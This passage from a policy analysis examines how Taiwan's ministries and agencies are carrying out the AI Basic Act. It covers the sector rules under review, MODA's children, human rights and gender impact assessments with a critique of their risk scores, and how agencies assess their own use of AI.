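Article 17 would not apply if the hospital had only tested the software on old scans, but it would apply once doctors used the results to treat patients. It is less clear whether the article would apply to a silent trial, in which the software reads new scans as they arrive but nobody sees its output, because the test takes place in a real environment without affecting anyone's care.

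### What ministries have documented

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public inventory of the laws under review, for the whole government or for any single ministry. Agencies may keep such lists internally, and the Act does not require them to publish any. The public material is a mixture of older rules and separate projects, many of which began before the Act passed.

| Field | Document or step | Type | Began before the Act? |
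|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Principles of October 2023 and guidelines of June 2024 | Guidance | Yes |
| Insurance | Industry rules on AI, amended in 2026 | Self-regulation | Yes |
| Health | Medical Devices Act | Statute | Yes |
| Labour | Workplace AI guidance planned for October 2026 | Guidance | No |
| Education | Premier's instruction of May 2026 to assess AI risks | Policy instruction | No |
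| Transport | Sandbox for unmanned vehicles | Statute | Yes |
| Data | Bill on data sharing and reuse | Draft statute | Yes |
| Data | Licence for government-supplied training text | Licence terms | Apparently |
| Personal data | Personal Data Protection Act | Statute | Yes |

Finance has the most developed guidance. The chapters of the Financial Supervisory Commission's *金融業運用人工智慧(AI)指引* (2024) cover accountability, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and sustainability, which closely match the principles the legislature adopted 18 months later. The commission may therefore find that little of its guidance conflicts with the Act, but guidance does not necessarily give a customer a remedy. In *人工智慧歧視與可解釋人工智慧*, 楊岳平 (2026) notes that the Act and the guidelines both call for fairness, but that the opacity of AI decisions makes discrimination in lending hard to control. He proposes using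 explainable AI to address this and examines the supporting legal measures it may require.

Under the insurance industry's self-regulatory rules on using AI systems (*保險業運用人工智慧系統自律規範*), insurers should define each side's responsibilities when they obtain an AI system from an outside supplier. This resembles the allocation that Article 17 calls for, but a contract between insurer and supplier does not settle what a policyholder can claim. The 2026 amendment to the rules is weak evidence of an Article 18 review, because the explanation given for the new wording is that the commission had replaced its directions on outsourcing with a formal regulation.

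*淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題* (2024) noted that Taiwan had not yet made or amended any data law specifically for AI. MODA's bill would be a substantial change. According to the April report, the bill is meant to improve the quality of open data, promote sharing by agencies and industry, and let people contribute data for the public good. It also fits the duty in Article 13 to set up data-sharing mechanisms, though MODA sent it to the Cabinet nearly two months before the legislature passed the Act.

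MODA also supplies some training data without a change to copyright law. It wrote a standard licence for text that government bodies hold the rights to, and opened a collection of datasets on 24 December 2025, the day after the Act passed. By April the collection held more than 3,000. The licence reduces developers' legal risk in using that material, but it doesn't cover privately owned books or news.

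Ministries have less freedom when personal data is involved. Article 14 requires sector authorities to work with the data protection authority to avoid unnecessary data collection and build privacy into AI systems. The Personal Data Protection Act already gives medical records special protection, so a hospital cannot treat the AI Basic Act's support for data sharing as permission to release them.

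Less has been published about other ministries' work. Focus Taiwan reported only that the premier had asked the education ministry to strengthen AI literacy, train teachers and assess risks. The health, education and transport authorities may still be active, because ministries often work on drafts for months before publishing them.

The NSTC's September statement on the two-year programme is broad. 謝 reported that Su Chen-kang said the work would cover both developing AI models and using them across industries. Su was responding to calls from AI company leaders abroad to slow the development of the most advanced models. In reporting his remarks, 謝 does not name any statute that the government plans to amend.

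## How government assesses AI's effects on rights and its own use of AI

In resolutions adopted with the Act, the legislature asked for published assessments of AI's effects on children and young people, human rights and gender. It also raised the idea of a standing mechanism to assess these effects regularly. The Ministry of Digital Affairs provides the full text of the resolutions on its website, together with the Act.

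The agencies' timetable set 20 March 2026 for sending the reports to the legislature and posting them online, but MODA's page on the assessments lists the release date as 22 March. On 23 March, the legislature's deadline, the ministry's gender equality group was still telling staff to post the gender report, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部性別平等專案小組 115 年度第 1 次會議紀錄* (2026). That instruction may predate the meeting, and a day or two makes little difference to the reports' value.

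### How MODA produced the three reports

The work took nine weeks. Between 16 and 21 January, MODA agreed on a questionnaire with other ministries and asked them to suggest experts. Three ministers without portfolio chaired a launch meeting on 23 January, and the survey ran from 27 January to 13 February. On 9 February, people from medicine, education, law, social work and civil society gave their views in consultations. MODA then drafted the reports in four days, took comments from experts and ministries, and confirmed the text at a meeting on 12 March.

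MODA used one questionnaire for all three reports. It consulted about 30 experts and counted 38 valid responses, some from government agencies. The questionnaire covered 18 types of risk and, for nearly every type, described three scenarios, one for each report. On deepfakes, for example, it asked separately about harm to children, to people of different genders, and to anyone's autonomy or dignity.

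Respondents scored each scenario from 1 to 5 for its likelihood in Taiwan and from 1 to 5 for its impact, meaning how much damage it would do. MODA multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25. In the human rights report, AI that generates illegal or harmful content averaged 4.39 for likelihood and 4.32 for impact, for a score of 18.96.

These were the three highest scores in the human rights report, in the children's report (*AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告*) and in the gender report (*AI 應用發展性別影響評估報告*):

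| Report | Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI makes cyberattacks easier | 4.67 | 4.10 | 19.11 |
| Human rights | AI generates illegal or harmful content | 4.39 | 4.32 | 18.96 |
| Human rights | Deepfakes impersonate people or fake their image or voice | 4.55 | 4.09 | 18.60 |
| Children | Deepfake fraud, or extortion with synthetic sexual images | 4.40 | 4.23 | 18.62 |
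| Children | Algorithmic feeds push particular content | 4.56 | 3.96 | 18.06 |
| Children | AI generates or spreads unsuitable content | 4.19 | 4.12 | 17.22 |
| Gender | Deepfakes, including intimate images made without consent | 4.58 | 4.26 | 19.52 |
| Gender | AI-written messages for sexual harassment and fraud | 4.33 | 4.17 | 18.06 |
| Gender | AI generates or spreads content involving gender violence | 4.19 | 4.30 | 18.02 |

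Most of these are deliberate abuses that already appear in the news. Harms from ordinary decision-making scored lower, with biased AI fourteenth of 18 in the human rights report and fifteenth in the children's report. One reason may be that people who rarely see a harm will probably underestimate how common it is. Experts also commented that algorithmic discrimination can be spread over many individual cases, which makes it hard to notice or prove.

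### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores do not measure harm. MODA explains in all three reports that the scores record the relative judgments of one group of experts at one time, and that nobody should use them alone to compare the reports or set policy priorities. The gender report's 19.52 for deepfakes therefore does not show that deepfakes hurt women more than children. MODA doesn't always follow its own advice, because it also concludes from the high averages that the risks are generally "medium to high".

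The people affected had little say because, according to MODA, the short schedule left it relying on expert questionnaires and meetings. The children's report lists children and their carers among those who could not be adequately heard. MODA also chose experts it could readily reach, and concedes that they gave limited coverage to some disadvantaged groups. The rankings may therefore be inaccurate for those groups.

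The scores also seem to rest on fewer than 38 answers. The cyberattack scenario's average of 4.67 cannot come from 38 whole-number answers, but it and the scenario's other figures can come from 21. The top gender scenario fits 19 respondents, and many of the averages on children fit about 25. People probably skipped subjects outside their field, since the form let them mark which of the three they were focusing on. All three reports shared a single question on intellectual property, and the human rights report's figures for it do fit 38.

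With groups this small, close rankings mean very little. If one of the 21 people had rated the impact of cyberattacks a point lower, illegal content would have come first. Deepfakes' first place in the gender report is more reliable, because they lead by almost 1.5 points.

Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives a rare disaster (1 × 5) the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1), although a government concerned with basic rights should usually worry more about the disaster. MODA's commentary partly allows for this by picking out risks whose impact exceeds their likelihood, but it makes mistakes. The human rights report describes manipulation by AI as one of these risks, but its own table scores manipulation 4.14 for likelihood and 3.67 for impact.

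The written comments are often more useful than the numbers because they describe how harm happens. In the human rights report, experts cite the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm and Denmark's AI screening of welfare cases as systems that can disadvantage migrant or low-income families if nobody intervenes. They add that human review may be a formality, because in practice reviewers treat an algorithm's flag as nearly conclusive. An expert in the gender report warns that a medical model trained mostly on male patients may miss heart attack symptoms in women.

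The children's report also cites a 2025 study by the Child Welfare League Foundation, a Taiwanese charity, of distressed teenagers who had sought help. Of these, 46.5% tended to turn to generative AI to express their feelings, compared with 41.1% who went to school counsellors and 30.4% who went to mental health professionals. Some of the experts feared that chatbots would replace human contact or fail a child at risk of suicide, while others thought they could give socially isolated children some initial support.

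### Proposals without commitments

Each report separates existing measures from the experts' proposals. The existing measures include 2023 amendments to four laws that created a basis for reporting and removing AI-altered sexual images. MODA was also adding child-related tests to its evaluation of AI products.

For children, the experts suggest turning off behaviour-based recommendations by default on minors' accounts and keeping human review for important decisions. Almost every scenario in the children's survey also drew a call for a complaints channel. For human rights, the experts suggest checking training data and testing for unequal effects before an AI system is deployed. MODA labels all of these as directions for further study, not as policy decisions or administrative commitments.

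The reports leave follow-up mainly to existing bodies, such as the human rights working groups inside ministries. These groups know their fields, but they will have to fit AI in alongside all their other work. The standing mechanism is still under deliberation, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) page on the assessments. In August, MODA's gender equality group told the ministry's units to build gender perspectives into digital and AI policy plans, according to its *數位發展部性別平等專案小組 115 年度第 2 次會議紀錄* (2026). That instruction may improve individual plans, but it is not a second assessment.

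A standing mechanism could also start from rights. MODA began with a list of technological risks and asked whom each might hurt. *臺灣人工智慧發展的人權治理意見書* (2025), an opinion paper on the human rights governance of AI in Taiwan, starts with international instruments, including the two UN covenants and the conventions on racial discrimination and on women. This approach would make it easier to notice rights that a list of technological risks misses. More time would also let MODA interview people already affected by AI systems, which it says it wants to do.

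### Article 19 and agencies' own use of AI

Lack of human review in decisions by governments and companies came sixth in the human rights report, with a score of 17.16. Article 19 of the Act addresses the government's side of this problem by requiring agencies to assess and control the risks of their own AI use. This duty applies whether or not a use is found to be high-risk.

MODA's smart government plan for 2026 to 2030, which the Cabinet approved on 1 April, shows that agencies already use AI for very different purposes. A chatbot answers civil servants' questions about personnel rules, including office calendars and typhoon closures. At the Ministry of Justice, AI reads the case files that police send to prosecutors, drafts closing documents in drunk-driving cases and helps with the wording on repeat offences. A mistake about someone's criminal record could lead to a heavier sentence,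 whereas a wrong answer about a holiday is easy to correct.

According to Chung, Premier Cho's deadlines for this work applied to agencies "at all levels", which would include city and county governments. The premier has less control over elected mayors than over his own ministers, but Article 19 binds local governments in any case.

Agencies had little time to use MODA's new risk classification framework for their assessments, which were due in July. MODA issued the final version on 7 July, less than four weeks before the deadline even if that meant the end of the month. The framework's checklist is the closest thing to a template for the assessments, but MODA designed it for ministries that regulate industries. An agency can follow the same steps, from listing uses to choosing responses, but would need to adapt the questions to its own decisions.

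Agencies also have guidance that predates the Act. Under a 2023 Cabinet guideline, officials are not to write confidential documents with generative AI or rely on its output as the only basis for a decision. MODA's Public Sector AI Playbook (公部門人工智慧應用參考手冊) covers a whole project, from defining the problem to running the finished service. MODA published the first edition in December 2024, a year before the Act passed, and revised it two weeks after the Act was promulgated. The new edition has 95 pages, with about three on risk management and 36 on introducing AI services. Other parts deal with ethics, data safety and governance, but the page counts suggest that MODA wrote the manual mainly to help agencies adopt AI.

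The government also planned to issue AI competency guidelines for civil servants in June. According to Chung, MODA and the Directorate-General of Personnel Administration, which manages the civil service, are preparing them. Under the smart government plan, senior IT managers should learn to plan AI projects and check that they are lawful, technical staff should learn to build AI services, and other staff should learn to operate them. Some of these other staff may have to overrule an AI system, which takes more than knowing how to operate it. In the gender report, experts worry that frontline workers on gender violence cases will come to rely on a system's score instead of professional judgment.

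It is unclear how many agencies finished their assessments by July. The timetable reported by Focus Taiwan and Chung does not require agencies to publish them, so an agency could have met the deadline without the public knowing. The internal controls are not due until 2027.

MODA's plan includes a yearly national survey that could provide some indirect evidence. The draft questions cover whether people know when a government service uses AI, how it protects their data and how to seek a remedy if it harms their rights. But MODA intends to combine the answers with measures of convenience and happiness into one index, with a target of 8 out of 10. The government could reach that target with fast services even if few people knew how to seek a remedy, so the separate answers will be more informative than the total.

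### Judging an agency's assessment

Suppose a county uses AI to rank applications for housing subsidies. This case is invented, but the human rights report lists housing subsidies among the public decisions that AI may support. A reader could test the county's assessment with these questions:

| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the AI affect? | It "assists" staff | Staff start at the top of its ranking, so a low place can mean no subsidy |
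| Who checks the result? | A human makes the final decision | How long officials spend on each file, and how often they change the ranking |
| Who bears the errors? | One overall accuracy figure | Error rates for disabled, Indigenous, older and rural applicants |
| What can an applicant do? | Call a general hotline | Learn that AI was used, get reasons and ask a named office for a new decision |
| When will the county look again? | "Regularly" | On a set date and after every major change to the model |
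| What would make it stop? | No answer | A stated error level at which staff return to manual ranking |

The date of the assessment also matters, because if the county had already bought the system and announced the service, it had a strong reason to find the risks acceptable. An assessment that led the county to change or drop part of the project is better evidence that someone took it seriously.

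The answer about human checking needs the most care. If officials accept the ranking in 99% of cases, the system may be very good, or the officials may be approving whatever it produces. The county can find out which by giving some officials a sample of files without the AI's ranking and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.
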